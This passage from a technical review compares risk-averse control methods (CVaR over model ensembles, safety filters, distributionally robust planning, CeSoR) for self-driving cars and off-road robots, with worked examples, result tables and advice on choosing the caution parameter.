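Stachowicz and Levine's method, RACER, applies CVaR to the predictions of an ensemble of networks. They train a one-tenth-scale car on real ground, where a rollover can damage it and a person has to set it upright. Each network takes the car's state and an action and outputs a probability for each of a fixed list of possible returns. A policy network learns to choose actions for which the pooled distribution has a high CVaR. A cap on the commanded speed starts low and rises only as long as raising it also raises the CVaR. If the networks' predictions for speeds above the cap differ, the CVaR there is low and the cap stays where it is.

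The networks might happen to agree about speeds the car has never tried, so the training also narrows the predicted distribution for actions the car has taken and widens it for actions beyond the cap. This makes the car careful about unfamiliar speeds, but in unfamiliar places its caution still depends on the networks disagreeing.

Their theorem that pooling never gives a higher value than averaging the models' own CVaRs follows from the optimisation formula for CVaR. For any threshold $c$, the pooled distribution's average shortfall equals the average of the models' shortfalls. The pooled CVaR uses one $c$ for all the models, whereas each model's own CVaR uses the $c$ that is best for that model. The average of the separate CVaRs is therefore at least as high, with equality only if a single threshold is best for every model.

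Models can therefore disagree without lowering the pooled CVaR below the average of their individual CVaRs. Stachowicz and Levine give an example. Suppose one model predicts a return of 20 or 10 with equal probability, and another predicts 20 or −10. At α = 0.5, their CVaRs are 10 and −10, which average zero. The worst half of the pooled distribution is an equal mix of 10 and −10, so its CVaR is also zero. The models disagree about how bad the tail is, but any threshold between 10 and 20 separates the worse half of returns from the better half in both.

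A second theorem shows that the gap is at most the average Wasserstein distance between the tail of the pooled distribution and the tail of each model's distribution. In the example, this upper bound is 10 although the gap is zero. Stachowicz and Levine found that the gap followed the bound closely for randomly generated distributions, so they regard such examples as atypical.

### Fewer rollovers while learning

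On a figure-eight course, the real car failed twice during training with RACER and four times with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning method. Two of SAC's failures happened above 2 metres per second, but neither of RACER's did. RACER's final laps were also faster, at 5.2 seconds compared with 5.9 for SAC. RACER had exactly half as many failures as SAC, although the paper's introduction describes the reduction as more than half. Counts this small could easily differ by chance.

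The simulated tests are more informative. Each figure below averages five training runs of 250,000 steps, and failure means a rollover.

| Method | Flat ground: failures | Flat ground: final speed (m/s) | Bumpy ground: failures | Bumpy ground: final speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 ± 35 | 5.87 | 363 ± 56 | 4.23 |
| SAC with a separate failure predictor that rejects risky actions | 245 ± 34 | 5.91 | 265 ± 86 | 3.99 |
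| CVaR of a normal distribution | 253 ± 71 | 2.33 | 445 ± 59 | 3.85 |
| RACER without model uncertainty | 122 ± 17 | 6.10 | 165 ± 29 | 4.60 |
| RACER without the speed cap | 108 ± 9 | **6.92** | 152 ± 35 | **4.67** |
| RACER | **69** ± 4 | 6.81 | **100** ± 9 | 4.59 |

Removing model uncertainty increased the number of rollovers by 77% on flat ground and 65% on bumpy ground. This is direct evidence that CVaR over model uncertainty can prevent failures that CVaR over outcome uncertainty alone does not. But the comparison seems to remove both the ensemble and the forced uncertainty about untried speeds, so it does not show how much each contributed.

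The version that assumed normally distributed returns did badly. This fits the earlier objection that a normal distribution leaves out rare, severe failures, but the version was also unstable in training, which may explain the result.

One simulated rollover shows how the ensemble helps. Shortly before the car tipped over, only one of the networks predicted a possible rollover. The average predicted return stayed high, but the CVaR at α = 0.1 dropped sharply. In another run, the policy reacted to a similar warning by steering downhill, in the direction of the roll, as experienced off-road drivers do, and this kept the car from tipping over.

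These experiments count failures during learning, when much of what the car encounters is new to it. They do not separately test the car in unfamiliar scenes, for example by training it on one kind of ground and driving it on another. RACER also requires the designer to know in advance that some actions, such as driving slowly, are fairly safe. Stachowicz and Levine say that RACER would not be enough for a full-size car, because it reduces failures without eliminating them.

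### Pooling the models or averaging their tails

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* presents RUDC, which also uses an ensemble, here of five networks that predict distributions of returns. But its policy learns to maximise the average of the networks' CVaRs, at α = 0.25. RUDC measures the networks' disagreement separately, as the standard deviation of those CVaRs, and uses it to adjust a safety filter.

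The choice between pooling and averaging matters when only one network predicts a danger. Suppose a car enters an unfamiliar junction, and four of five networks predict a return of zero for driving on. The fifth predicts some probability of a crash, which has a return of −100. The table shows the results at α = 0.1.

| Crash probability under the fifth model | CVaR of the pooled distribution | Average of the models' CVaRs | Standard deviation of the models' CVaRs |
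|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −10 | −10 | 20 |
| 10% | −20 | −20 | 40 |
| 20% | −40 | −20 | 40 |
| 50% | −100 | −20 | 40 |

If the fifth model assigns the crash a probability of no more than α, pooling and averaging give the same result. At higher probabilities, the average stays at −20 while the pooled CVaR keeps falling. Pooling therefore protects the car better if the fifth model alone is right, but averaging limits the harm if that model is badly trained.

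The two systems also differ in how disagreement spreads from later states to earlier ones. Each network in RACER learns from its own prediction for the next step, so when the networks disagree about a later state, their predictions for earlier states also differ. RUDC trains all its networks towards the ensemble's average prediction for the next step, which removes much of this disagreement. Disagreement in RUDC may therefore rise only when the car is already close to the unfamiliar situation.

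RUDC's filter uses a control barrier function, which measures how far the car is from an unsafe state. Here the function is

$$h = d^2 - d_{\min}^2,$$

where $d$ is the distance to another vehicle and $d_{\min}$ the required distance. If $h$ may fall by at most a fraction $\kappa$ in each time step, it can approach zero but never cross it. The filter finds the steering and acceleration closest to the policy's choice that satisfy this rule. RUDC adds an allowance $\delta$ that depends on the uncertainty $\sigma$. Leaving out a learned correction for errors in the motion model, the condition becomes

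$$h_{k+1} \ge (1-\kappa)\,h_k - \delta(\sigma).$$

The allowance is positive when $\sigma$ is below its usual 95th percentile, which loosens the filter. Above that level it is negative and tightens the filter, twice as steeply beyond the 97.5th percentile. When the allowance is positive, $h$ can go from zero to negative in the next step, so in ordinary states the filter no longer guarantees the required distance. The paper does not make this drawback clear.

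The uncertainty $\sigma$ combines disagreement between the networks with the spread within each network's tail, so a busy junction can tighten the filter even if it is familiar.

RUDC's tests used a simulated junction without traffic lights. One task had ordinary traffic, and the other was a left turn through traffic of about 30 vehicles per kilometre, compared with 20 in training. The table gives percentages of drives. Violations are collisions and breaches of traffic rules, and the remaining drives ran out of time.

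| Policy | Ordinary traffic: success | Ordinary traffic: violations | Dense traffic: success | Dense traffic: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 75.4 | 21.1 | 61.3 | 35.3 |
| RUDC without the filter | 89.4 | 10.1 | 83.3 | 15.5 |
| Fixed filter | 9.2 | 4.6 | 8.5 | **3.4** |
| RUDC | **92.3** | **4.5** | **86.3** | 7.9 |

In ordinary traffic, the car with the fixed filter waited at the junction until time ran out on 86% of drives. The uncertainty signal therefore helped mainly by letting the filter loosen. The comparison does not include a fixed filter with a constant allowance, which might have achieved some of the same improvement without measuring uncertainty.

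The dense traffic was only mildly unfamiliar, since the car had already trained at the same type of junction. One other drive came closer to a truly unfamiliar scene, with three crashed cars blocking the route while a moving car came close. The uncertainty rose sharply, the filter made the car brake, and the car slowly drove around the obstruction. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the paper does not show how the policy would have handled the scene without the filter, so the filter may not have been necessary.

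### Slippery ground and unfamiliar ground

An off-road vehicle may be able to recognise a bush but unable to predict whether the bush will stop it. Cai and colleagues treat this as outcome uncertainty in EVORA, which plans with the CVaR of traction. They drive the robot for five or ten minutes and record its traction, the fraction of the commanded speed it achieves, on each patch of ground. A network then learns to predict a distribution of traction from the terrain's type and shape. For vegetation, this distribution often has two peaks, because some plants give way while similar-looking ones do not.

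Besides penalising paths across terrain that was rare in the training data, EVORA makes its traction predictions less certain there. The rarer the terrain, the more the system blends its predicted distribution with a uniform one, which gives every level of traction the same probability. Suppose the network predicts a traction of exactly 0.8, but the terrain is rare enough for the uniform distribution to make up half of the blend. The average traction then falls to 0.65 and the CVaR at α = 0.2 to 0.2. CVaR can therefore respond to model uncertainty here even though it acts on a single distribution. At α = 0.9, however, the CVaR is 0.62, close to the average.

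On synthetic terrain, EVORA's measure of familiarity distinguished new slopes and heights from known ones with a ROC-AUC of 80% when Cai and colleagues trained it together with the traction network, and 67% when they trained it separately.

The first hardware trial tested only outcome uncertainty. A car 33 centimetres long drove two laps of an indoor track with artificial turf and fake trees, where it could take either a detour or a shortcut through vegetation. The track had a new layout but the same materials as in training. With α = 0.8, the car completed all five runs and had the best times. A planner that used average traction turned too late for the shortcut. A planner that sampled many outcomes and took the CVaR of travel time usually chose the detour, and sometimes stopped near obstacles. The car's computer could handle only 400 samples for that method, compared with 1,024 in simulation.

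A legged robot then walked through tall grass and bushes outdoors, six times with each planner. CVaR at α = 0.9 gave the best times. The planner that used average traction constantly had to correct the robot's heading, because the robot often turned less than the plan assumed.

Cai and colleagues tested the system on unfamiliar ground in two further experiments. In simulation, they trained it on data from one forest and tested it on data from another, with α = 0.2. Avoiding unfamiliar terrain raised the success rate by up to 30% but made journeys longer. In the hardware test, with α = 0.9, the legged robot had to cross vegetation much taller than any in its training data. Without the familiarity check, the robot sometimes got stuck, and a person had to steer it to a place where it could continue. With the check, it completed all six trials without help.

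Both versions in each experiment used CVaR, so CVaR of the predicted traction alone was not enough on unfamiliar ground. The hardware result fits the calculation above, in which a tail fraction of 0.9 adds almost no caution. The robot in these tests could take a longer route or stop safely, which a car in fast traffic cannot always do.

### A truck at a junction with a blocked view

Familiar traffic can also be dangerous if the driver cannot see it. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, simulated a 12-metre truck that had to cross a road while obstacles hid the approaching cars. A network predicted the distribution of returns for stopping, keeping the same speed or driving on, and the policy chose the action with the highest CVaR. The cars never braked for the truck, which made collisions more frequent.

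When traffic was sparse, a policy that maximised the average return drove through at full speed unless it detected a car. It collided on 10.8% of drives and took 15.8 seconds on average. With α = 0.5, the truck slowed before the hidden area, and collisions fell to 0.1% while the average time rose to 24.0 seconds.

The study's rewards explain why the fast policy was optimal on average. Crossing earned 10 points, a collision lost 10, and each second of delay reduced the value of a later reward by 5%. If we use the average times and ignore a penalty for near misses, driving fast is worth about 3.5 points and driving slowly about 2.9. CVaR at α = 0.5 doubles the weight on collisions, which lowers the value of driving fast to about 2.5 and makes driving slowly the better choice. A larger penalty for collisions could have the same effect, but Hoel and colleagues point out that very unequal rewards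 can disrupt training.

The dense-traffic experiments compared CVaR with a simple stopping rule. The rule takes a policy trained on average returns and makes the truck stop before the junction if the standard deviation of the policy's predicted return exceeds a limit. All policies ran on the same 1,000 test drives, and the results are averages over five training runs.

| Policy | Collisions (%) | Crossing time (s) |
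|---|---|---|
| Average return (α = 1) | 1.7 | 33.0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.75 | 1.0 | 34.2 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0.6 | 37.0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 0.4 | 40.6 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 0.2 | 45.0 |
| Average return, stop if the standard deviation exceeds 3 | 0.5 | 34.7 |
| Average return, stop if the standard deviation exceeds 2 | 0.2 | 39.2 |
| Average return, stop if the standard deviation exceeds 1 | 0.0 | 61.2 |

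The stopping rule matched the collision rate of CVaR at α = 0.1 and saved about six seconds per crossing. The rule depends on having a safe alternative, which the truck has before it enters the junction but not once it is inside.

The stopping rule is also easier to adjust, because an engineer can change its limit after training, while CVaR requires a new policy for each α. Suppose a vehicle can give up for a return of 0 or continue to a second decision, where it can take a safe action that returns 1 or a risky one that returns 10 or −4 with equal probability. A policy trained to maximise average return would take the risky action, so it predicts a return of 10 or −4 for continuing. If an engineer switches this policy to α = 0.5, continuing appears to have a CVaR of −4 and the vehicle gives up. A policy trained at α = 0.5 would continue, take the safe action and get 1. Hoel and colleagues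 use a similar example to criticise an earlier driving study by Bernhard, Pollok and Knoll, which lowered α after training. The earlier study did report fewer collisions, so changing α after training may work in practice, but it isn't guaranteed to produce sensible decisions.

### Unfamiliar speeds and a backup plan

None of these CVaR results involved unfamiliar traffic. To handle it, Hoel and colleagues measured the variance in predicted average returns across an ensemble of ten networks. If the variance exceeded a limit and the truck could still stop before the junction, it did so. Otherwise, it followed the policy.

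To encourage disagreement in unfamiliar situations, they added to each network in the ensemble a second one with random weights that never changed. Training adjusts the original network to compensate for the fixed one wherever there is data. Elsewhere nothing corrects for the fixed network, so the random differences remain. RUDC uses the same technique. If the fixed part is too small, the networks agree even in situations absent from the training data.

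The cars drove at up to 15 metres per second in training, and the test raised this maximum to as much as 25. The truck started close to the junction with a clear view, so hidden cars could not affect the result. Without a limit on the variance, collisions increased considerably as the cars got faster. With a strict limit, collisions stayed close to zero, but the truck more often waited until time ran out.

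This is a controlled test of recovery from an unfamiliar scene, since only the speed of the traffic changed. But the policies maximised average returns, so the improvement came from detecting the unfamiliar speed and stopping, and the test does not show whether CVaR would have helped. CVaR of a single network's predicted returns may well not have helped, because if a network has learned only from slower cars, even its worst predicted outcomes are based on slower cars.

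### Planning against many possible futures

A planner can also apply CVaR to explicit predictions of where other road users will go. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action*, argue that many planners lose safety information by reducing these predictions to a single future. If an oncoming car might turn left or drive straight, the average of the two paths lies between them, where the car is unlikely to go. A planner that avoids only this average path could collide with the car whether it turns or drives straight.

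Their system takes as input the recent movements of the car and the ten nearest road users, along with the lanes and pedestrian crossings. A diffusion model then generates possible futures by starting from random numbers and removing noise step by step until they form a plausible set of movements for everyone in the scene. Different random numbers give different futures. Because the model generates all the movements together, each future can reflect how the drivers react to one another.

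The planner starts from the model's predicted path for the car itself, then repeatedly adjusts the controls to reduce a weighted sum of squared costs for comfort, progress and safety. A CVaR constraint limits how badly the plan can violate the safety requirements across the worst sampled futures. The plan can therefore be slightly inconvenient in most futures in order to avoid a serious conflict in a few.

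Meng and colleagues train the predictor and the planner together by passing errors in the plan back through the optimisation. This favours accurate prediction of the movements that affect the car's decision. They report better safety, efficiency and comfort than earlier planners on two large sets of recorded traffic, Waymo Open Motion and Argoverse 2, including in closed-loop tests. Neither set was designed to test unfamiliar scenes, so these results mainly concern outcome uncertainty.

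RUDC's filter handles other vehicles more simply. It assumes each one keeps its current speed and direction, and it changes the safety rule as uncertainty rises. This takes little computation, and the whole system needed about 22 milliseconds per decision on a powerful computer. But the filter cannot prepare for a particular manoeuvre, such as a sudden left turn, whereas a planner that samples possible futures can if that turn is among the samples.

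### When every forecast is wrong

CVaR over forecasts fails in an unfamiliar scene if all the forecasts share an error. Suppose a car is 60 metres from a junction and the truck needs three seconds to cross. The predictor has learned from traffic moving at 10 to 15 metres per second, so every sampled future has the car arriving after four to six seconds. Crossing is safe in all of them, so CVaR permits it at any α. If the car is driving at 25 metres per second, it arrives after 2.4 seconds and hits the truck. Drawing more samples would not help, because they would come from the same wrong distribution.

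Meng and colleagues' system predicts movements only for the ten nearest road users, so its predicted futures would not include a fast vehicle further away. They would also leave out any object that the system does not recognise as a road user.

Distributionally robust planners also consider distributions near the predicted one. With a Wasserstein distance limit of $\epsilon$, arrival times can change by up to $\epsilon$ on average over all cases. The worst such distribution concentrates the whole change on the earliest fraction α of arrivals, so each of these can move by $\epsilon/\alpha$. With $\epsilon$ = 0.1 seconds and α = 0.05, the worst arrivals become two seconds earlier, at about two seconds instead of four. The truck would then wait, even though no sampled car drove faster than 15 metres per second.

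The size of the set is hard to choose, as it is for Fang and colleagues' controller. In the example, $\epsilon$ = 0.04 would make the worst arrivals only 0.8 seconds earlier, and the truck would still cross. But if the planner uses $\epsilon$ = 0.1 everywhere, it will also require two extra seconds at junctions where its predictions are accurate.

*DRO-EDL-MPC* (2025) adjusts the size of the set to how confident a neural network is in what it perceives. The car can then drive normally when the network is confident and leave a larger margin when it is not. This improves on a fixed size only if the network's confidence drops in unfamiliar scenes. If the network confidently misjudges the speed of an approaching car, the set stays small and the planner may still choose to cross.

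## What caution costs in average performance, and how to set it

A planner that leaves larger margins loses time in every scene where its predictions were right. On a fixed set of cases, a plan chosen by CVaR or a mean-variance objective can match the best average score available but not exceed it. Of the three plans that five models scored earlier, A averages −2, B averages −4 and C averages −3.2. Choosing B instead of A lowers the average score by 2 points, and choosing C instead of A lowers it by 1.2.

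The cost also has an upper limit. Let $Q$ be the plan with the best average and $P$ the plan with the best CVaR. The average of $P$ is at least as high as its CVaR, which is at least as high as the CVaR of $Q$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}[R_P] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[R_Q] - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R_Q).$$

If $P$ is instead the best plan under the variance form of the mean-variance objective, then

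$$\mathbb{E}[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}[R_P] \;\le\; \lambda\,\big(\mathrm{Var}(R_Q) - \mathrm{Var}(R_P)\big).$$

The penalty weight λ is therefore the most points of average performance the planner will give up for each unit of variance it removes. At λ = 1, moving from A to B removes 4 units of variance and lowers the average by 2 points. Both limits are close to zero when the models nearly agree about the best-average plan, so caution about model uncertainty should lower average performance only slightly on familiar roads.

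### Why measured performance can still rise

These limits apply to averages over the cases the planner used, and a test drive may not resemble those cases. Plan A looks better than B because only one model in five gives it −6. If that model is right with probability $p$, A's average is $-1 - 5p$, which falls below B's −4 once $p$ exceeds 0.6. Equal weighting sets $p$ at 0.2, but nobody has measured how often each model is right in unfamiliar scenes. A planner using CVaR stops choosing A when α falls below one-third, because CVaR can then give that model a weight above 0.6. Choosing α therefore means deciding how far the equal weights could be from the true probabilities.

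If the model is wrong, caution can appear to worsen average performance when it actually improves it. In Henaff and colleagues' study, the unpenalised policy had the better predicted driving cost but failed every drive, while penalised policies succeeded on about 70%.

Caution can also help a policy learn. RACER's cars crashed less and were driving faster by the end of training. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that with fewer crashes in the data, the networks waste less capacity representing rare extremes.

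### The trade-off curve

Running a planner at several values of α or λ and plotting safety against progress gives a trade-off curve. The junction experiments of Hoel and colleagues provide enough points to calculate the trade-off for each step along the curve. For their dense-traffic results, the table shows the extra crossing time divided by the reduction in collisions.

| Change in α | Reduction in collisions (percentage points) | Extra time per crossing (s) | Extra driving time per collision avoided (min) |
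|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0.75 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 0.75 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 12 |
| 0.5 to 0.25 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 30 |
| 0.25 to 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 37 |

The last two rows are rough, since they depend on a difference of two collisions per thousand drives. Still, the waiting time added per collision avoided clearly rises as α falls. That rise alone doesn't justify stopping at α = 0.75, because 37 minutes of waiting, spread over 500 trucks, is a small delay in exchange for avoiding a collision.

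Some levels of caution are worse than others for both average performance and safety. Stachowicz and Levine varied α for their simulated car and found that moderate caution (α of about 0.1) gave higher speeds and far fewer failures than no caution. At 0.05 and below, speed dropped sharply, so a designer who tested only the extremes would have missed the best settings.

The time lost to caution also depends on which kind of uncertainty the policy limits. Hoel and colleagues also tested a policy that stopped before the junction if either the spread of predicted outcomes or the disagreement between networks was too high. With a moderate limit on outcome spread alone, the truck collided on 0.3% of drives and took 47.2 seconds. Tightening that limit eliminated the collisions but raised the time to 71.1 seconds. Keeping the moderate limit and adding one on disagreement also eliminated the collisions,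 and the truck took only 48.9 seconds.

If the cases and the list of plans stay the same, raising λ can never raise the chosen plan's average score, but lowering α can. Suppose five models give plan H scores of −4, −1, −1, −1 and −1, and plan J scores of −3, −3, 0, 0 and 0. The planner chooses J at α = 1, H at α = 0.4 and J again at α = 0.2, so the average goes from −1.2 to −1.6 and back. An engineer should therefore test intermediate values of α instead of assuming that they give intermediate averages.

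### Blending the average with CVaR

Brown and colleagues avoid relying on CVaR alone by maximising

$$w\,\mathbb{E}[R] + (1-w)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R),$$

where $w$ runs from 0 (pure CVaR) to 1 (pure average). They call the method Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning, or BROIL. With plans A, B and C at α = 0.2, pure CVaR cannot separate B from C. Any $w$ between 0 and 0.625 selects C, and a larger $w$ selects A. Even a tiny weight on the average therefore rules out B and limits the cost to 1.2 points.

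Brown and colleagues ran experiments on uncertainty about goals. In one, a factory machine ages through four stages, and at each stage the policy can replace its parts or do nothing. Doing nothing carries a small penalty on average, but the penalty is uncertain, with a tail that grows as the machine ages. They sampled 2,000 possible reward functions and set α to 0.01, so the tail contained 20 of them. The policy that maximised average return never replaced anything. The policy that optimised only CVaR always replaced parts in the last stage and sometimes did so in the second and third. Policies between these extremes greatly improved CVaR with only a small loss of average return.

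The other experiment used a grid of white and red cells. A demonstrator kept to white cells but never visited one corner, so the demonstration did not show whether a shortcut from there through red cells was acceptable. At α = 0.05, the policy with the best average return took the shortcut. Surprisingly, the policy that maximised the CVaR of its return did too, though it crossed only the red cell at the far edge, because white cells might also be penalised and a long detour would cross many of them. When Brown and colleagues instead measured each policy's return relative to the demonstrator's, the policy that maximised CVaR alone avoided red cells, and raising $w$ gradually brought the shortcut back.

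A driving planner could likewise subtract a reference plan's score under each model. This would help with the useless network in the earlier example, which scored every plan −40. Plan D scored −6, −7 and −8 under the other three networks, and plan E scored −2, −2 and −14. With D as the reference, E's scores become 4, 5, −6 and 0. The useless network no longer determines the minimum, so even the worst-case objective rates E as riskier than D.

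### Keeping CVaR optimal and then improving the average

An objective that blends CVaR with average performance can sacrifice some CVaR for a better average. Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, prevent this by optimizing CVaR first and using the average only to choose among the policies with the best CVaR. They also consider requiring a minimum CVaR, but point out that a designer may not know which minimum is achievable.

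Their method uses the fact that a drive can go so well that it can no longer end in the tail. In their example, converted to scores, one run in ten ends at −10 whatever the policy does, so the best CVaR at α = 0.1 is −10. On the other nine runs, any action that cannot take the total below −10 leaves the CVaR unchanged. An existing method chose the action with the best worst case, which lowered average return without improving the CVaR. Their method chooses the action with the best average return among those that cannot take the total below the VaR.

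The optimisation formula for CVaR shows why this is safe. With the threshold $c$ fixed at the VaR, an action that can't take the total below $c$ adds no shortfall, so the CVaR cannot fall. This holds for any starting policy. It is less certain that the starting policy has the best possible CVaR, because that claim depends on Chow and colleagues' method, which Hau and colleagues later showed can fail.

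One of the four tests involved planning routes across Los Angeles, using data from 263 freeway sensors, with extra random variation to represent rare traffic jams. The table gives journey times in minutes over 20,000 simulated trips.

| Objective | α | Average journey | Average of the slowest 2% | Average of the slowest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average only | 1 | **120.2** | 316.0 | 217.9 |
| CVaR only | 0.02 | 167.4 | **210.2** | – |
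| CVaR, then average | 0.02 | 164.1 | 211.2 | – |
| CVaR only | 0.2 | 134.1 | – | 172.1 |
| CVaR, then average | 0.2 | 132.8 | – | **171.6** |

At α = 0.02, caution shortened the slowest journeys by about 105 minutes but made the average journey about 44 minutes longer, even with the improved method. Most travellers would probably reject that trade-off. At α = 0.2, the average journey was only about 13 minutes longer.

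Optimising average performance as a secondary objective recovered 7% of the average performance lost to caution in the driving test at α = 0.02, compared with 71% in a test about managing a shop's stock. One likely reason is that a jam can occur late in a journey, so the car is rarely certain to avoid the tail until it has almost arrived. Rigter notes that the method assumes exact knowledge of all the probabilities, so these figures cover caution about uncertain outcomes but not about an unfamiliar road.

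A planner that compares ensemble scores can do the equivalent by finding the best CVaR and then, among the plans that achieve it, choosing the one with the highest average. Network scores almost never tie exactly, so the planner would need a tolerance, such as accepting any plan within half a point of the best CVaR.

### How excess caution shows in driving

An overcautious car may wait at a junction while usable gaps go by, drive much slower than traffic, or brake for harmless objects. It may fail to merge onto a highway and miss its exit, or run out of time on a detour.

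In Hoel and colleagues' simulation, the truck received 10 points for crossing and −10 for a collision, and waiting had no direct penalty, so a cautious truck can get stuck. Ignoring the discount for delay, crossing with a collision probability $p$ no greater than α has a CVaR of $10 - 20p/\alpha$. This is negative when $p$ exceeds $\alpha/2$, and waiting forever then scores higher. The truck would refuse any gap with a collision risk above 5% at α = 0.1, or above 0.5% at α = 0.01, and would never cross if no safer gap appeared.

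Collision counts alone make a car that waits too long look excellent. In RUDC's dense-traffic test, the car with the fixed safety filter had the fewest violations but completed fewer than one drive in ten. Success rates avoid this mistake, but they don't distinguish waiting too long from crashing. A useful report gives the shares of drives that ended in success, a violation or a timeout.

Other common measures can mislead. Infractions per kilometre is uninformative for a car that hardly moves, because both the infractions and the distance are small. An average journey time that excludes unfinished drives can improve when a policy becomes more timid. Comparing times only on routes that both policies completed avoids this problem, as long as the report also gives the number of timeouts.

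### When a cautious learner never sees success

Poor average performance can also come from a training failure rather than from caution itself. Like EPOpt, many CVaR methods train only on the worst fraction α of each batch of simulated drives. At α = 0.05, this discards 95% of the data, including nearly every drive that went well. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) call the result "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*.

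They demonstrate it in a maze with a short path and a long one. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step subtracts 1 point, up to a total of 32. In 20% of runs, a guard watches the short path and charges a toll that averages 32 points. The short path has the best average return, but the long path has the best CVaR. During ordinary CVaR training, the agent took the long path in up to half of the runs in a batch, but none of these was ever among the worst 5%, so the training never used them.

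In most batches, all of the worst runs missed the target and returned exactly −32. Each run in the tail changes the policy in proportion to the gap between its return and the tail's upper edge. If all these returns are equal, the gap is zero and learning stops. Suppose a fraction β of runs, larger than α, tie for the lowest return. With $N$ runs per batch, Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of escaping within $n$ training steps is at most

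$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

With 400 runs per batch, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the chance of escaping in a million steps is below one in ten million. Larger batches make escape even less likely, because the worst 5% of a large batch is almost always all tied runs.

The proposed remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. Training starts at α = 1, so the policy learns from all the runs, and α then falls steadily to its target, which it reaches after 80% of training. A sampler also makes difficult conditions more common, for example by having a guard present more often, and the training reweights the runs to correct for this. In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when both parts were used. With the falling α alone, it learned to take the short path, and with the sampler alone, training ignored the successful runs.

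Another test used a simple driving game in which a car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds. The leader chooses an action every 1.5 seconds and brakes hard with a probability of 0.2% each time, so about 4% of drives include an emergency stop. At α = 0.01, the ordinary CVaR learner stayed too far behind the leader, and its CVaR was worse than that of a policy trained only for the average. CeSoR improved CVaR by 28% over both. It kept a safer distance than the average-trained policy, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare accidents that policy had.

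The driving result suggests checking whether a CVaR-trained policy has at least as high a CVaR as an average-trained one on the same cases, as it would if it had the best possible CVaR. If its CVaR is lower, the training has failed, and its poor average doesn't measure how much caution reduces average performance. Planners that score candidate plans while driving, such as robust imitative planning, don't have this training problem. CeSoR requires control over the training conditions, which is possible in a simulator but not with a fixed set of recordings.

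### Choosing α or λ

Engineers should choose the level of caution using held-out scenes that differ from the training data, because in familiar scenes caution mostly lowers average performance and helps little. In UMBRELLA's small left-turn test, an engineer who tuned the pessimism on familiar scenes would have switched it off, although it seemed to help in unfamiliar ones.

To create suitable shifts, an engineer can remove one kind of road, such as roundabouts, from the training data, train the ensemble on the rest, and run closed-loop tests on the removed kind at several settings. The engineer then repeats this with other kinds, such as hills and unusual junctions, and saves at least one kind of shift for the final test. A setting that works acceptably on all the shifts is a safer choice than the best setting for one. In CARNOVEL, for example, the worst-case objective did slightly better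 than averaging on roundabouts but worse on hills.

These comparisons need many drives. Distinguishing a 70% success rate from 75% by two standard errors takes about 640 independent drives at each setting, and repeated drives on the same route provide less information. To choose from the resulting curve, a team can agree on the lowest acceptable completion rate and then, among the settings that meet it, pick the one with the fewest serious violations.

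The ensemble must also be large enough for the chosen α. With five equally weighted models, it makes sense to test α at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, because values in between only blend neighbouring results. If 0.2 works best, the engineer should train more models before trying a smaller α. For the standard-deviation form with five models, the natural range for λ is 0 to 2, since a larger λ can value a plan below its lowest score. The variance form has no such range, because its λ depends on the units of the score.

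Good results on familiar roads do not show that an ensemble is large enough. Hoel and colleagues found that the number of networks hardly affected driving in ordinary traffic but did affect how well the truck detected dangerous situations when other cars drove unusually fast. It also helps to count how often the cautious objective selects a different plan from averaging. If it almost never does so in the held-out scenes, changing α or λ will have little effect, and the ensemble probably needs more diverse models.

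Finally, the planner needs a rule for scenes in which every plan scores badly. If the best plan has a CVaR of −30 and the next has −31, the planner chooses the first, even if the plans it chooses usually score about −5. Subtracting 25 points from every score doesn't change how CVaR or mean-variance ranks the plans, so no setting of α or λ can make the planner reject them all. A minimum acceptable score can do this. If no plan reaches the minimum, the car slows down, stops if it can do so safely, or hands over control, as it would when disagreement exceeds a threshold.

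An engineer can set this minimum from familiar drives, but should count false alarms per drive rather than per decision. At ten decisions a second, a minimum that rejects 1% of ordinary decisions would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Scores based on likelihood are normally lower at junctions, so they need a separate minimum there. The stopping manoeuvre also needs its own safety check, because a car that stops inside a junction may cause a collision.
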